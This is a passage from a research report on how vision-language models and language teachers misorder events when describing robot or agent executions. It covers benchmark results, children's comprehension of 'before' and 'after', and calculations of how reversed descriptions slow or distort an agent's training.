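Vision-language models usually receive only a sample of a video's frames, so two actions can both happen between one frame and the next. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the early frames show a lamp off and a notebook closed, and the late frames show the lamp on and the notebook open. The frames don't show which changed first, but Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the lamp did. It answered correctly after the researchers added two frames from the gap, which showed that the notebook was opened first.

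A simple calculation gives a sense of how often sampling hides the order. Suppose that two actions each leave a lasting change, that the changes happen g seconds apart, and that frames come every Δ seconds. If g is smaller than Δ and the timing of the frames is random, the chance that no frame falls between the two changes is

1 − g/Δ.

Thirty-two frames from a ten-minute task are about 19 seconds apart. If two changes happen five seconds apart, there is a 74% chance that no frame separates them. At one frame per second, a frame always falls between changes that are more than a second apart. This is another reason to expect few reversals in the captions that Meng and colleagues audited.

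The problem is worse for actions that leave no lasting change, such as touching or lifting something, because they are visible only in frames taken while they happen. In Feng and colleagues' sparse sets of frames, 87% of such actions left no evidence, compared with 14% to 25% for other kinds of action.

EvOrderBench measures whether models answer "unclear" when the frames don't establish the order of events. It has 579 episodes, each with one question and four sets of frames, and the correct answer depends on which set the model is given. Of the 2,316 sets, 1,127 leave the order open. Comparisons use sets with the same number of frames, so input length can't explain the results. The prompt includes an instruction to choose an order only if the images establish it, and not to infer one from typical routines.

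When the frames didn't settle the order, the three closed models correctly answered "unclear" 91% to 97% of the time. The best open model scored 83.3%, and ten of the twelve open models that ran without step-by-step reasoning scored below 50%. Being good at ordering frames didn't ensure that a model recognized when the order was unclear. For example, MiniCPM-V4.7 was right 93.9% of the time when the frames settled the order, but answered "unclear" only 21.6% of the time when they didn't.

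How often a model withheld an answer depended on what was missing from the frames.

| Model | Neither action shown | One action shown | Both shown, order open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.2% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 91.5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 91.0% | 50.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.4% | 6.5% | 24.4% |
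| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the open models seem to answer whenever the frames look relevant to the question, even if the frames don't show enough to answer it. A larger model isn't always safer. Qwen3-VL-32B withheld an answer more often than the 8-billion-parameter version when both actions were visible, but less often when only one was.

Models often put two actions in order even when they could tell that the frames established only one. Feng and colleagues separately asked six models which actions the frames established. When a model correctly answered that only one was established, five of the six still ordered the two actions in 69% to 100% of cases. Models also tended to put the visible action first. It came first in 52.6% of these cases, but individual models placed it first in 52% to 88% of the answers they gave. A describer with this habit would report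 whichever step the camera caught as the earlier one, even when it happened later.

The guesses were better than chance. When a model chose the same action regardless of which letter labeled it, its guess matched the true order 58% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and on what was missing. Without any images, the models were right only about half the time, so they can't have been relying on which action usually comes first. The frames must have contained hints, such as one object lying on top of another. On a test that required an answer, these guesses would be scored as knowledge, but when the descriptions are used for training, every wrong guess gives the learner a false description.

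As a rough estimate, suppose the frames don't show which step came first in a fifth of step pairs. Suppose also that a model states an order for 76% of those pairs, as Qwen3-VL-32B did when both actions were visible, and that a quarter of its guesses are wrong. About 4% of all pairs would then be reversed. The one-fifth figure is pure supposition, because Feng and colleagues chose their frames deliberately and didn't measure how often ordinary sampling leaves the order unclear.

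Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's share of correct "unclear" answers from 69.5% to 83.3% and also improved its ordering. But it introduced a new mistake. In one case, the model noticed that a green object was already in place in the first frame and a red one wasn't, and concluded that someone had placed the green one first. That may be true, but the question was about what happened during the clip. If a person had put the green object there before a robot's episode began, a description based on this reasoning would credit the robot with a step it never took.

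Models that write descriptions may commit to an order more often than these results suggest, because nobody offers them "unclear" as an option. They could leave the order open by writing "it turned on the lamp and opened the notebook", but a learner may still infer an order from it.

### Reporting the usual order

People tend to misremember a routine as having happened in its normal order, and models can make similar errors because they have learned which events usually follow which. Ahn and colleagues tested this on instructional videos with three to six events each. They asked three models to put a list of each video's events in order, once for the original video and once for a version with its events shuffled.

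| Model | Original videos in the right order | Shuffled videos in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 2.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.6% | 2.6% |

These figures come from one of two video collections, and the results for the other were similar. A random ordering of four events would be correct 4.2% of the time.

To test whether models made these errors because they defaulted to the usual order of events, the researchers looked at the videos that a model had ordered correctly in the original version but incorrectly in the shuffled one. For every model and collection, the model had given the same answer both times for between 78% and 93% of these videos. In one video, someone arranges stones in a circle around pine needles, lights the needles and looks at the ashes. When the researchers swapped the first and last events, GPT-4o still put the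 stones first and the ashes last.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In the campfire example, the model received a list of events already in the usual order, so it could have given the same answer by copying the list, without any expectations about campfires. The shuffled videos are also stranger than anything a robot is likely to do, because ashes can't come before the fire that made them. A model might reasonably treat such a video as badly edited. A robot that sticks a label on a box before packing it has done something unusual but possible, so models may be more likely to treat that order as real.

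Clips played backwards provide evidence of order errors that doesn't depend on lists. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) tested seven small open models with questions about 95 such clips, presented as normal videos. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL fell from 79% accuracy on the original clips to 56% on the reversed ones. In six of the seven models, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers would have been right for the forward clip, compared with about 37% if the errors had been random. For example, when shown a reversed time-lapse of a building going up, models answered that someone was constructing it, although the video showed it coming down.

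In a pilot study for *ArrowGEV*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked the model when an event such as "opening a door" occurred in a video, then asked again with the video reversed. In the reversed video the door closes, so the event no longer occurs, but the model often pointed to the same stretch of video anyway. The question may have encouraged this by implying that the event happened, a hint that a describer doesn't get. Still, the result suggests that a model can recognise a door and a hand and name the event without registering which way the door moved.

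Both backwards-video experiments concern the direction of a single event. A teacher could get that right and still misorder two events, or order two events correctly and get the direction of one wrong. The two errors do similar harm, though. If a robot should have picked up a cup but put it down instead, a description that says it picked the cup up creates a false training example.

A model's bias toward the usual order can also be hard to spot in an overall error rate. Suppose a robot follows the usual order in 90% of its executions, and a model always reports that order regardless of what the video shows. Its descriptions will be right 90% of the time, but wrong about every execution in which the robot followed a different order. Collecting more descriptions from the same model won't average out these errors, because they all replace the actual order with the usual one.

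### Reading order from position codes

A model can also get the order of frames from position codes instead of the images. Before a vision-language model processes a video, its software turns each frame into numerical vectors and attaches codes that record their place in the sequence. Normally the images and the codes agree, so you can't tell from a correct answer which of them the model used.

Rahman separated the effects of frame order and the codes by reversing the frames while leaving the codes in forward order. For comparison, Rahman also gave the same models an ordinary backwards video, in which the frames and codes agreed. Some questions asked how the scene changed and offered two possible answers. On the ordinary backwards video, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL described the change as it appeared on screen 78% and 77% of the time, respectively. When the codes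 ran forwards, Qwen3-VL still did so 69% of the time, but Molmo2 fell to 15% and otherwise described the original, forward change. Molmo2 received the same images both times, so the codes alone reversed most of its answers.

Questions about the direction of movement, which had four possible answers, showed the same pattern. The share of answers that matched the images fell from 60% to 8% for Molmo2 and from 79% to 65% for Qwen3-VL. Scrambling the codes while leaving the frames in the correct order lowered Molmo2's score nearly as much as scrambling the frames did, but lowered Qwen3-VL's by only 3 to 6 points. A third model family, PerceptionLM, fell between the two. Rahman tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

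The forward bias described earlier is too weak to explain Molmo2's behaviour. On clips of reversed events under normal conditions, the bias produced the forward answer about 30% of the time. When the codes conflicted, Molmo2 gave that answer up to 97% of the time on one set of questions.

When the frames and the codes agree, a model can read either and get the right order, so the experiment doesn't show how often models fail in normal use, and Rahman doesn't claim that it does. The danger comes from faults elsewhere in the system, such as a program that combines recordings from two cameras on a robot and gives some of the frames the wrong codes. A model like Molmo2 would then tend to describe events in the order of the codes, while a model like Qwen3-VL would mostly follow the order of the images. If the program instead put the frames in the wrong order but kept their original codes, Molmo2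 would be more reliable.

Ordinary benchmark scores don't reveal this difference. Both families gained about 20 points from seeing the whole video instead of a single frame, and both did much worse when the researcher shuffled the frames. Someone using those results to choose a model for writing descriptions would have no reason to prefer either family.

### Describing a text log

Agents that use software or websites often leave a text log that lists their actions in order. A language model that summarises the log doesn't have to infer the order from sampled frames, but it could still rearrange the steps to match a familiar routine, start with the outcome, or group steps that served the same goal.

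The NextMe-800 project includes a similar task, though its log describes a person's day. A language model receives the timestamped captions as text and combines them into longer events, repeating this until a few broad activities cover each recording. Meng and colleagues gave the model little chance to misstate the order. Each summary has to describe a single goal, and the prompt forbids strings of actions joined by words like "then". The model also lists which captions each summary covers. A program checks that every caption appears exactly once and calculates the start and end times from the captions. The audit of 613 segments covered the captions written from video, so it doesn't measure how accurate these summaries are.

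This design protects the order of events partly by removing detail. In one recording, a single activity, "I work on RL homework", runs from 14:23 to 17:54, although the volunteer also chatted on WeChat, browsed videos and adjusted the air conditioning during that time. The summary is fair but omits the interruptions, as a person who remembers events by goal might. Summarizing an agent's log in the same way would give a description such as "book a flight", which is true and has no steps to misorder, but would be no use for teaching the agent to compare prices before it pays.

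Ding's check of relabelled goals for web agents comes closest to measuring how often descriptions that list the steps get their order wrong, but it gives no separate rate for these errors.

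## How do "before", "after" and "then" get mislearned?

A true description can still mislead a learner that doesn't know what "before", "after" or "then" means. English has at least five common ways to say that A happened and then B. Suppose a robot pressed a red button (A) and then a blue one (B).

| Form | Example | Named first | Order inferred by ignoring the connective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | "It pressed red, then blue" | red | right |
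| A before B | "It pressed red before it pressed blue" | red | right |
| After A, B | "After it pressed red, it pressed blue" | red | right |
| B after A | "It pressed blue after it pressed red" | blue | wrong |
| Before B, A | "Before it pressed blue, it pressed red" | blue | wrong |

The first three forms list events in the order they happened, so a learner using the order-of-mention strategy will understand them but get "B after A" and "Before B, A" backwards.

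### Why chronological descriptions can't teach the connectives

If a teacher always names the steps in the order they happened, a learner could ignore "then", "before" and "after" and still match every description to its execution. The descriptions therefore contain no evidence about what these words mean, even though the teacher uses them correctly every time.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let M be the rule of following the connective's meaning, and O the rule of following order of mention. After the learner sees an execution e with the description d, its relative confidence in the two rules is

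P(M | e, d) / P(O | e, d) = [P(M) / P(O)] × [P(e | d, M) / P(e | d, O)].

If the description is chronological, both rules predict the same order, so the last fraction is 1 and the learner's relative confidence doesn't change, however many such descriptions it sees. The learner ends up with whichever rule it favoured at the start, and order of mention is the simpler one because it doesn't require knowing what the words mean.

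Real teachers sometimes mention the later step first. If 95% of descriptions are chronological, the order-of-mention strategy would score 95% on a test with the same mix of sentences. It would score 60% on a test with equal numbers of the five forms, and zero on the two non-chronological forms. An ideal learner would drop the strategy after a few exceptions, but a neural network that adjusts its parameters slightly after each example might keep it for much longer, since the strategy is usually right.

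The exceptions may also be too similar to one another. Clark suggested that a speaker who starts from the later event will usually say "blue after red". In that case, 1,000 descriptions might include 50 exceptions, all in the form "B after A". A learner could fit every description with the rule "follow order of mention unless 'after' comes between the two steps". This rule gives the wrong order for "Before B, A", but none of the descriptions contradicts it.

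Familiar tasks create a similar problem. An agent that always does things in their usual order will correctly obey "fill the kettle before you switch it on" without understanding "before". To learn the word from examples, it needs some where the usual order and the order of mention are both wrong, or at least some where the usual order is wrong and others where the order of mention is wrong.

This argument applies most directly to agents that learn language only from the teacher, such as the small networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained from random starting parameters. An agent built on a pretrained language model has already been trained on a lot of other text containing these connectives, so it may start with a strong bias toward the right rule.

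### The order-of-mention strategy in children

Clark identified the order-of-mention strategy in an experiment, published in 1971, in which three- to five-year-olds used toys to act out sentences with "before" and "after". Most three-year-olds and some four-year-olds acted out the chronological sentences correctly and got the non-chronological ones wrong. Later experiments of this kind gave conflicting results on whether chronological sentences are easier. One reason may be that acting out a sentence is a poor test of order, as Makrodimitris and Schulz point out in *Comprehension of complex sentences containing temporal connectives*. Children often perform only one of the two events, so their response doesn't show which event they think came first.

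In *Young Children's Comprehension of Temporal Relations in Complex Sentences*, Blything, Davies and Cain (2015) gave 91 children aged three to seven a simpler task. The children watched two short cartoons, heard a sentence such as "he put on the sandals, before he ate the burger", and touched the cartoon that showed what happened first. Three- to four-year-olds did better on sentences that mentioned the events in the order they happened than on sentences that reversed it. Four- to six-year-olds did better on "A before B" than on "Before B, A", but about equally well on the two forms with "after". Six- to seven-year-olds did well on all four forms, and the order of mention had no significant effect.

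Blything and Cain (2016), in *Children's processing and comprehension of complex sentences containing temporal connectives*, ran a similar experiment with 108 children. They used only pairs of events with no usual order, asked for quick answers, and told the children to touch what happened last.

| Age | A before B | After A, B | Before B, A | B after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 63% | 63% | 42% | 44% |
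| 4–5 | 70% | 75% | 45% | 58% |
| 5–6 | 82% | 80% | 63% | 69% |
| 6–7 | 86% | 84% | 66% | 69% |

Guessing would give 50%. Children under about five and a half did better than that on chronological sentences, but not reliably on the others. Older children scored above chance on all four forms, but their scores were 11 to 20 points lower when the sentence reversed the order of events.

A child who always followed the strategy would score 100% on the chronological forms and 0% on the others, but the youngest group averaged 63% and about 43%. If each of their answers was either a guess or an application of the strategy, they used the strategy for only about 14% to 26% of their answers.

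The question may also have exaggerated the pattern. A child who touched whatever the sentence mentioned last would get chronological sentences right and the others wrong, just like a child using the order-of-mention strategy. The 2015 experiment asked what happened first, so this habit would have had the opposite effect, yet the youngest children still did better on chronological sentences. This makes the 2015 result better evidence for the strategy, though the difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.03).

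### What older children get wrong

Some children have trouble with these sentences long after they have stopped relying on order of mention. Wagner and Holt (2023), in *Time after time*, tested 65 English-speaking children aged seven to twelve, who heard a sentence, saw a picture of each event and chose the one that happened first. Accuracy was above 92% for "before", whatever the order of mention. For "after", it was 85% when the events had a usual order and 62% when they didn't. It was lowest for "B after A" sentences with no usual order, at 52%, which is close to guessing. Accuracy didn't improve significantly with age, but there were only 10 to 12 children of each age, so the experiment could easily have missed some improvement. There were also only two sentences of each type, so one confusing sentence could have had a large effect.

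Makrodimitris and Schulz used a task that avoids children choosing the last-mentioned event. Sixty Greek-speaking children aged six to twelve heard a sentence and chose between two pairs of pictures showing the same events in opposite orders. Greek places "before" and "after" at the start of their clauses, as English does, so the results are comparable with those for English. The children were right 91% to 94% of the time on three of the sentence forms, but only 74% on "B after A". Overall accuracy rose from 82% among six- and seven-year-olds to about 92% among the two older groups, and adults made almost no errors.

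The researchers also looked at each child separately, and counted a form as mastered if the child got at least five of its six sentences right. Twenty-nine children had mastered all four forms, and eighteen had mastered all but "B after A". Only five had mastered just the two chronological forms, which is the pattern the order-of-mention strategy would predict. Twenty-three children had mastered "Before B, A" but not "B after A", and none showed the opposite pattern.

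This evidence shows that human learners can adopt the order-of-mention strategy and that real sentences give them enough opportunity to do so, but only tests of a given agent can establish whether it will do the same. Children hear these words from many people in many settings, while an agent may depend on one teacher. However, an agent's training can include far more sentences in which the order of events is visible.

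### Rival explanations

Researchers disagree about why some of these sentences are harder than others. The main explanations make different predictions about the four forms with "before" and "after".

| Explanation | A before B | Before B, A | After A, B | B after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order is easier | easier | harder | easier | harder |
| "Before" has the simpler meaning | easier | easier | harder | harder |
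| Main clause first is easier | easier | harder | harder | easier |
| Memory load | easier | harder | harder | harder |
| Late correction | easier | easier | easier | harder |

Clark proposed an explanation based on word meaning, in which "before" marks an event as prior and children learn this positive feature sooner than its absence in "after". Some of the children in her 1971 study seemed to treat "after" as if it meant "before". However, only one of the 60 Greek-speaking children had mastered "before" in both positions and "after" in neither.

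The form of the question can make "before" look easier than "after", or the reverse. In a Dutch reading experiment with nine- to twelve-year-olds, Karlsson and colleagues (*Individual Differences in Children's Comprehension of Temporal Relations*) found that children did better with "before" when asked what happened first, and better with "after" when asked what happened last. A tendency to pick the event in the main clause would explain this, because the main clause names the earlier event in a "before" sentence and the later event in an "after" sentence. Wagner and Holt asked only what happened first, so the same tendency might account for part of the advantage they found for "before".

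In the Greek experiment, children found "B after A" much harder than "After A, B", and none of the 60 had mastered only the sentences that began with the main clause. The clause-order explanation is that a listener who hears the connective first has to remember it and the subordinate clause until the main clause arrives. If this were the main difficulty, "B after A" should have been easier.

Blything and colleagues propose that a sentence demands more of a child's memory if it reverses the order of events, starts with the connective, or uses "after", which children tend to learn as a connective later than "before". "A before B" has none of these features, and the other three forms each have two. This fits the 2015 experiment, in which four- to six-year-olds found "A before B" easier than "Before B, A" but found the two "after" forms equally hard. It also fits the 2016 experiment, in which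 children of the same ages who answered correctly were faster on "A before B" than on "Before B, A", with no such difference between the two "after" forms.

To test this explanation more directly, both experiments measured how many spoken digits children could repeat in order. Digit scores predicted accuracy even after accounting for age, whereas vocabulary added little. If memory explains the errors, children with better memories should also show a smaller gap in accuracy between chronological and non-chronological sentences. In 2016, they were more accurate in general, but the gap was no smaller. Blything and Cain suggest that the time pressure hid the effect. In the Greek experiment, however, once the analysis included both memory for digits and the ability to repeat whole sentences, only sentence repetition predicted accuracy. Repeating a long sentence also takes memory, so this result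 doesn't separate the two abilities very cleanly.

Makrodimitris and Schulz prefer an explanation based on late correction. A listener who hears "it pressed blue" expects the next event mentioned to have happened next, so "after it pressed red" forces them to move the blue button from first place to second. In "Before it pressed blue, it pressed red", the listener can tell from the first word that the order will be reversed and can prepare for it. This explanation fits their own results best and is also consistent with the very low score for "B after A" in Wagner and Holt's experiment. It doesn't fit the 2016 experiment, where "Before B, A" was at least as hard as "B after A" at every age.

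Another possibility is that children hear some forms more often than others. Wagner and Holt examined 3,997 uses of "before" and "after" by mothers in a database of conversations with American children. The two words were about equally common, but "after" more often had nothing to do with time, as in "look after", or came with a noun, as in "after supper". Mothers also tended to put the main clause first, especially with "before", where this keeps events in chronological order. Children therefore get less practice with "after" as a link between two clauses, which could explain why it is harder.

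Frequency and word meaning both predict that "before" will be easier, so an advantage for "before" can't distinguish the two explanations. To separate them, researchers would need learners who hear "after" more often in this role, which is hard to arrange for children but easy for artificial agents. *Iconicity affects children's comprehension of complex sentences* (De Ruiter, Theakston and colleagues, 2018) compared several explanations by testing 71 four- and five-year-olds on sentences with "before", "after", "because" and "if". Comprehension depended strongly on whether a sentence mentioned events in chronological order, and the frequency of the sentence types did not explain the results.

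No single explanation fits all these experiments, perhaps because different difficulties dominate at different ages. Order of mention accounts fairly well for the youngest children's errors, while "B after A" remains the main problem for many older children. The difficulty with "B after A" matters for teaching agents because it is probably the non-chronological form that teachers use most. Some of the explanations also apply to machines better than others. A network that processes a whole sentence at once doesn't have to hold one clause in memory while processing the next, but it can certainly have too few training examples.

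### Extra effort for adults

Adults usually understand all five forms, but non-chronological sentences seem to take more effort. In experiments, people read such sentences more slowly and recalled them less accurately. In 1998, Münte, Schiltz and Kutas recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people read sentences that began with "before" or "after". The "before" sentences produced a more negative voltage towards the front of the head than the "after" sentences, and the difference lasted for the whole sentence. The researchers attributed it to the extra work of putting the events back in order.

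Another possible explanation was that readers were keeping two possibilities in mind, because a clause with "before" doesn't establish that its event happened. A sentence that begins with "before" both reverses the order of events and leaves open whether the event in that clause happened, so such sentences can't show which of the two requires the effort.

Politzer-Ahles, Xiang and Almeida (2017), in *"Before" and "after"*, therefore also tested sentences with the connective in the middle. "The journal changed its policy after the scientist submitted the paper" is non-chronological, and replacing "after" with "before" makes it chronological. "After" should now produce the more negative voltage if the effort comes from order of mention, but there is no reason to expect this reversal if it comes from uncertainty about the event.

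The voltages of 20 adults reversed in the predicted way, but the statistical support is weak. The key comparison had a p-value of 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers had excluded 19 other participants, ten because of noisy recordings. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues argue that the result deserves more trust because they predicted it in advance. That is reasonable, but a larger experiment could still overturn the result.

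The researchers also checked whether the effect was larger when the event after "before" seemed less certain to have happened. They found no sign of this, but few of their sentences described very uncertain events, so uncertainty may still play some part. The experiment measured effort, not mistakes about order. Participants answered about 89% to 96% of the comprehension questions correctly, but only one question asked about time.

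### What the words leave open

People generally assume that a speaker reports events in the order they happened, so they hear "it opened the drawer and lifted the cup" as a sequence. A teacher could add "though not in that order" to that sentence without contradiction, but not to "it opened the drawer and then lifted the cup".

If a teacher always describes steps in the order they happened, the learner can't tell "and" from "and then", because the first step named comes first with both. This does little harm when someone asks the learner to "press red and blue", since either order will do. But if the teacher uses "and" regardless of which step came first, the steps joined by "and" will often be named out of order. A learner that hasn't separated "and" from "then" may conclude that "then" doesn't fix the order either.

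"Then" is the easiest of the three connectives to use correctly without understanding it. When it joins two steps, as in "A, then B", a true description always names the earlier step first, so a learner can simply assume that the steps happened in the order mentioned. It could still go wrong if the teacher's descriptions are false, or if it confuses this use of "then" with others, such as "if the light is on, then press red".

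Unlike "after", "before" doesn't imply that the event it introduces happened. "The robot stopped before it hit the wall" can be true even if the robot never hit the wall. The five forms are therefore equivalent only if both events happened. People usually assume that they did. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that the event introduced by "before" had happened, and the average rating was about 4.2.

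A learner can misread "before" in two ways. If it has learned that "A before B" means "do A, then do B", it may respond to "stop before you hit the wall" by stopping and then driving into the wall. If its teacher has mostly used "before" for accidents that the robot avoided, it may take "press red before you press blue" to mean "press red and leave blue alone". The teacher's descriptions could all be true in both cases. To interpret "before" correctly, the learner needs some idea of which events people want to happen.

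### Three ways to mislearn

A learner can get a connective wrong because it has no contrasting examples, because some examples are false, or because the teacher consistently swaps two words.

Without contrasting examples, the learner's error shows up only when someone uses a form the teacher avoided, such as "before you press blue, press red".

False examples give the learner evidence against the right rule. If the mistakes are random, a learner may still find the right meaning as long as true descriptions are common enough. The damage depends partly on which descriptions contain the mistakes. In the animation study by Landhäußer and colleagues, some writers who used many temporal expressions ended up describing the wrong order. If teachers make most of their mistakes when they tell events out of order, they will spoil the descriptions that could have taught the learner not to rely on order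 of mention. If a teacher means to say "it pressed blue after it pressed red" but says "before" instead, the learner loses a useful example of "after" and gains a false one of "before". If Clark is right that speakers seldom use "before", a few such slips could make up a large share of the learner's evidence about that word.

If a teacher always swaps "before" and "after", every description that uses either word is false, but no two of them conflict. The learner can therefore match this teacher perfectly while reversing the order for everyone else. Testing it with the same teacher's requests won't reveal the problem, however many there are.

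Testing all five forms can reveal which rule the learner has adopted. A learner that has swapped the meanings of "before" and "after" will follow "A, then B" correctly and get the other four backwards. One that follows order of mention will fail only on "B after A" and "Before B, A". Testing only "A, then B" would miss both problems, and adding only "B after A" would reveal an error but not which rule caused it.

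## What do order errors do to the agent's training?

Suppose that a robot can press a red and a blue button in either order. Its teacher describes each attempt as "press red, then blue" or "press blue, then red", and gets the order backwards in a fraction ε of descriptions. The robot learns what these sentences mean only from the teacher. This case is simple enough to calculate how much false descriptions slow the robot's learning and what they wrongly teach it. The two-button calculations are original to this report and apply published theory to order errors.

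### Slower convergence

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a version of ADEL, the algorithm that makes an agent's actions more probable given their description, converges to ideal behaviour under certain conditions. In this version the agent collects a batch of executions and descriptions, updates its policy once, and starts again with a fresh batch. Each round is an epoch. Let P*(e | s₁) be how often an ideal agent would produce the execution e from the start state s₁, averaged over all the requests it receives, and let Pₙ(e | s₁) be how often the learner produces it in epoch n. After t epochs,

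‖P*(e | s₁) − (1/t) Σ Pₙ(e | s₁)‖₂ ≤ (1/σ_min) · √(2 ln|A| / t),

where |A| is the number of actions available. The left side is the distance between the ideal mix of executions and the learner's average mix so far. The right side is a ceiling on that distance, which falls as training goes on.

The term σ_min depends on the teacher. It is calculated from a matrix of the teacher's probabilities, with a column for each execution and a row for each description.

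| | Robot pressed red first | Robot pressed blue first |
|---|---|---|
| "Press red, then blue" | 1 − ε | ε |
| "Press blue, then red" | ε | 1 − ε |

σ_min is the smallest singular value of this matrix, which here is |1 − 2ε|. It measures how much the mix of descriptions changes when the mix of executions changes. If it is small, the descriptions reveal little about what the robot did.

| Reversal rate ε | σ_min | Ceiling multiplied by | Epochs needed for the same ceiling |
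|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.6× |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4× |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 25× |
| 0.5 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A few reversals therefore do little harm, but the harm rises steeply as ε approaches one half. At one half, the teacher is equally likely to describe either order, regardless of which button came first. These numbers are upper bounds, so the harm in actual training could be smaller.

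When the teacher reverses the order more than half the time, the ceiling falls again, because a teacher who always reverses it is as informative as one who never does. However, the robot then learns the reversed language.

Leaving the order open does less harm than reversing it. If the teacher never reverses the order but says "press red and blue" in a fraction u of descriptions, σ_min is 1 − u, so leaving 20% of descriptions open has the same effect on the ceiling as reversing 10%. Judged by the ceiling alone, guessing is better than leaving the order open. If the teacher is unsure about 20% of executions and guesses right three times in four, it reverses only 5% of them, and σ_min is 0.9 instead of 0.8. But the wrong guesses add false examples to the training data, which "press red and blue" would not.

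### Which assumptions order errors break

The theorem covers only tasks with a single decision. Nguyen and colleagues note that two button presses can count as one decision if the robot chooses the whole sequence at the start. The theorem can therefore apply to questions of order, but it doesn't cover a robot that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. It also assumes that the policy is flexible enough to represent the best solution, that each update finds that solution, and that σ_min is above zero.

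Order errors mainly put at risk the assumption that the teacher is consistent, meaning that the teacher describes executions exactly as people would have requested them. The assumption still holds if people misorder steps in their requests at the same rate as the teacher does in descriptions. The table then shows the errors' full effect on the guarantee, though even an ideal robot would sometimes press the buttons in an order that the person didn't intend. More likely, requests are nearly always right, because people know what they want, while a teacher has to perceive and remember what happened. In that case the theorem doesn't apply, and the robot may converge to the wrong behaviour.

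The theorem's guarantee is weakest for rare requests, even when the teacher is consistent. The theorem covers the overall mix of executions, and a further step in the proof extends it to the response to each request. In that step, the error can grow by a factor of up to 2 divided by the request's probability. This factor is 4 for a request people make half the time and 20 for one they make a tenth of the time. People presumably ask for unusual orders least often, so those requests would have the weakest guarantee.

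### What a reversal teaches

Bayes' rule shows what the robot learns from an inconsistent teacher. Let r be the share of executions in which the robot pressed red first. If the robot fits its training data perfectly, the probability that it will press red first when someone asks for blue first is

rε / [rε + (1 − r)(1 − ε)].

If both orders are equally common, this equals ε. A robot that samples from what it learned makes order errors at the same rate as its teacher, while one that always takes the likelier order makes none if ε is below one half. Nguyen and colleagues' agents sampled their actions during training but took the likeliest action afterward, which should have protected them from occasional random errors.

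The protection fails when one order is rare. Suppose the robot presses red first in 90% of executions and the teacher reverses 10% of descriptions. Among 100 executions, the teacher wrongly describes 9 red-first executions as blue first and correctly describes 9 blue-first executions. A request for blue first is then equally likely to lead to either order. In general, the requested order is the likelier one only if the reversal rate is lower than the share of executions that had that order.

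| Share of blue-first executions | Errors when asked for blue first | Errors when asked for red first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |

These error rates are for a robot that samples and a teacher who reverses 10% of descriptions. In the last row, a robot that picks the likelier order instead would fail every request for blue first. Its overall success rate could still look good if few people ask for blue first.

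### How the errors can feed on themselves

An agent that learns with ADEL produces its own training executions, so its mistakes change the data for the next update. Suppose that 90% of requests are for red first, that all requests are correct, and that the teacher reverses 10% of descriptions. The robot starts out pressing each button first half the time. After one update, it gets 10% of the requests for blue first wrong. Because most requests are for red first, it now presses red first in 82% of executions, so the next batch contains more red-first executions that the teacher misdescribes as blue first. The error rate on requests for blue first rises to 34% after the second update, 54% after the third and 65% after the fourth, and it continues to rise towards 100%.

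The reason is that training settles only when the teacher's descriptions have the same mix of orders as the requests. If the robot always presses red first, this teacher says "press blue, then red" 10% of the time. Requests for blue first also make up 10% of the total, so the data contain no sign that the robot is doing anything wrong.

ADEL is partly protected because it mixes in executions that ignore the request. Nguyen and colleagues used a mixing weight of one half in their final experiments. If half of the two-button robot's training executions came from a source that used both orders equally, its error rate on requests for blue first would settle at about 20%. That is still twice the teacher's rate, but a robot that always chose the likelier order would get these requests right. Nguyen and colleagues also tried reducing the weight during training, which made learning faster in both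 test problems. This could be risky with a teacher who misorders steps, because it removes the executions that keep the rare order in the data.

### Errors towards the usual order

So far the teacher has been equally likely to reverse either order. People and vision-language models both tend to err towards the usual order, and this bias harms the agent's training differently. Suppose red first is the usual order, and the teacher always describes it correctly but misreports 40% of blue-first executions as red first.

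If the robot uses both orders equally, 100 executions produce 30 descriptions that say blue came first, all of them true, and 70 that say red came first, 20 of them false. The request for the unusual order, blue first, therefore has only correct examples but fewer of them, while 2 in 7 examples for the usual order are reversed executions.

Random and biased errors can be compared fairly by giving both teachers the same overall error rate.

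| Share of unusual executions | Teacher's errors | False among descriptions of the usual order | False among descriptions of the unusual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | random, 20% overall | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | biased, 20% overall | 29% | 0% |
| 10% | random, 4% overall | 0.5% | 27% |
| 10% | biased, 4% overall | 4.3% | 0% |

When the unusual order is rare, random errors mainly harm responses to requests for it, while biased errors don't affect those responses. An ideal learner would therefore do better with the biased teacher. A real network might not, because only 6% of the descriptions in the last row mention the unusual order, and the network may learn it poorly from so few.

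Biased errors are more dangerous when the robot mostly gets the order wrong. Suppose a robot switches a kettle on before filling it in 75% of executions, and the teacher wrongly reports the usual order in 40% of these but describes all other executions correctly. The teacher then describes 55% of all executions as filling the kettle and then switching it on, and more than half of those descriptions are false. A robot that assumes the most likely order would learn that "fill the kettle, then switch it on" means to switch it on first.

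Feedback can make biased errors better or worse, depending on how often people request the unusual order. When the robot starts out using both orders equally, it gets 29% of requests for the usual order wrong. If only 10% of requests are for the unusual order, the robot comes to use it less, and the error rate falls to about 7%. If half of the requests are for the unusual order, the error rate rises to 67%, because the teacher reports only 60% of unusual executions as unusual, and the robot has to use that order 83% of the time before half of the descriptions report it.

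### Longer tasks

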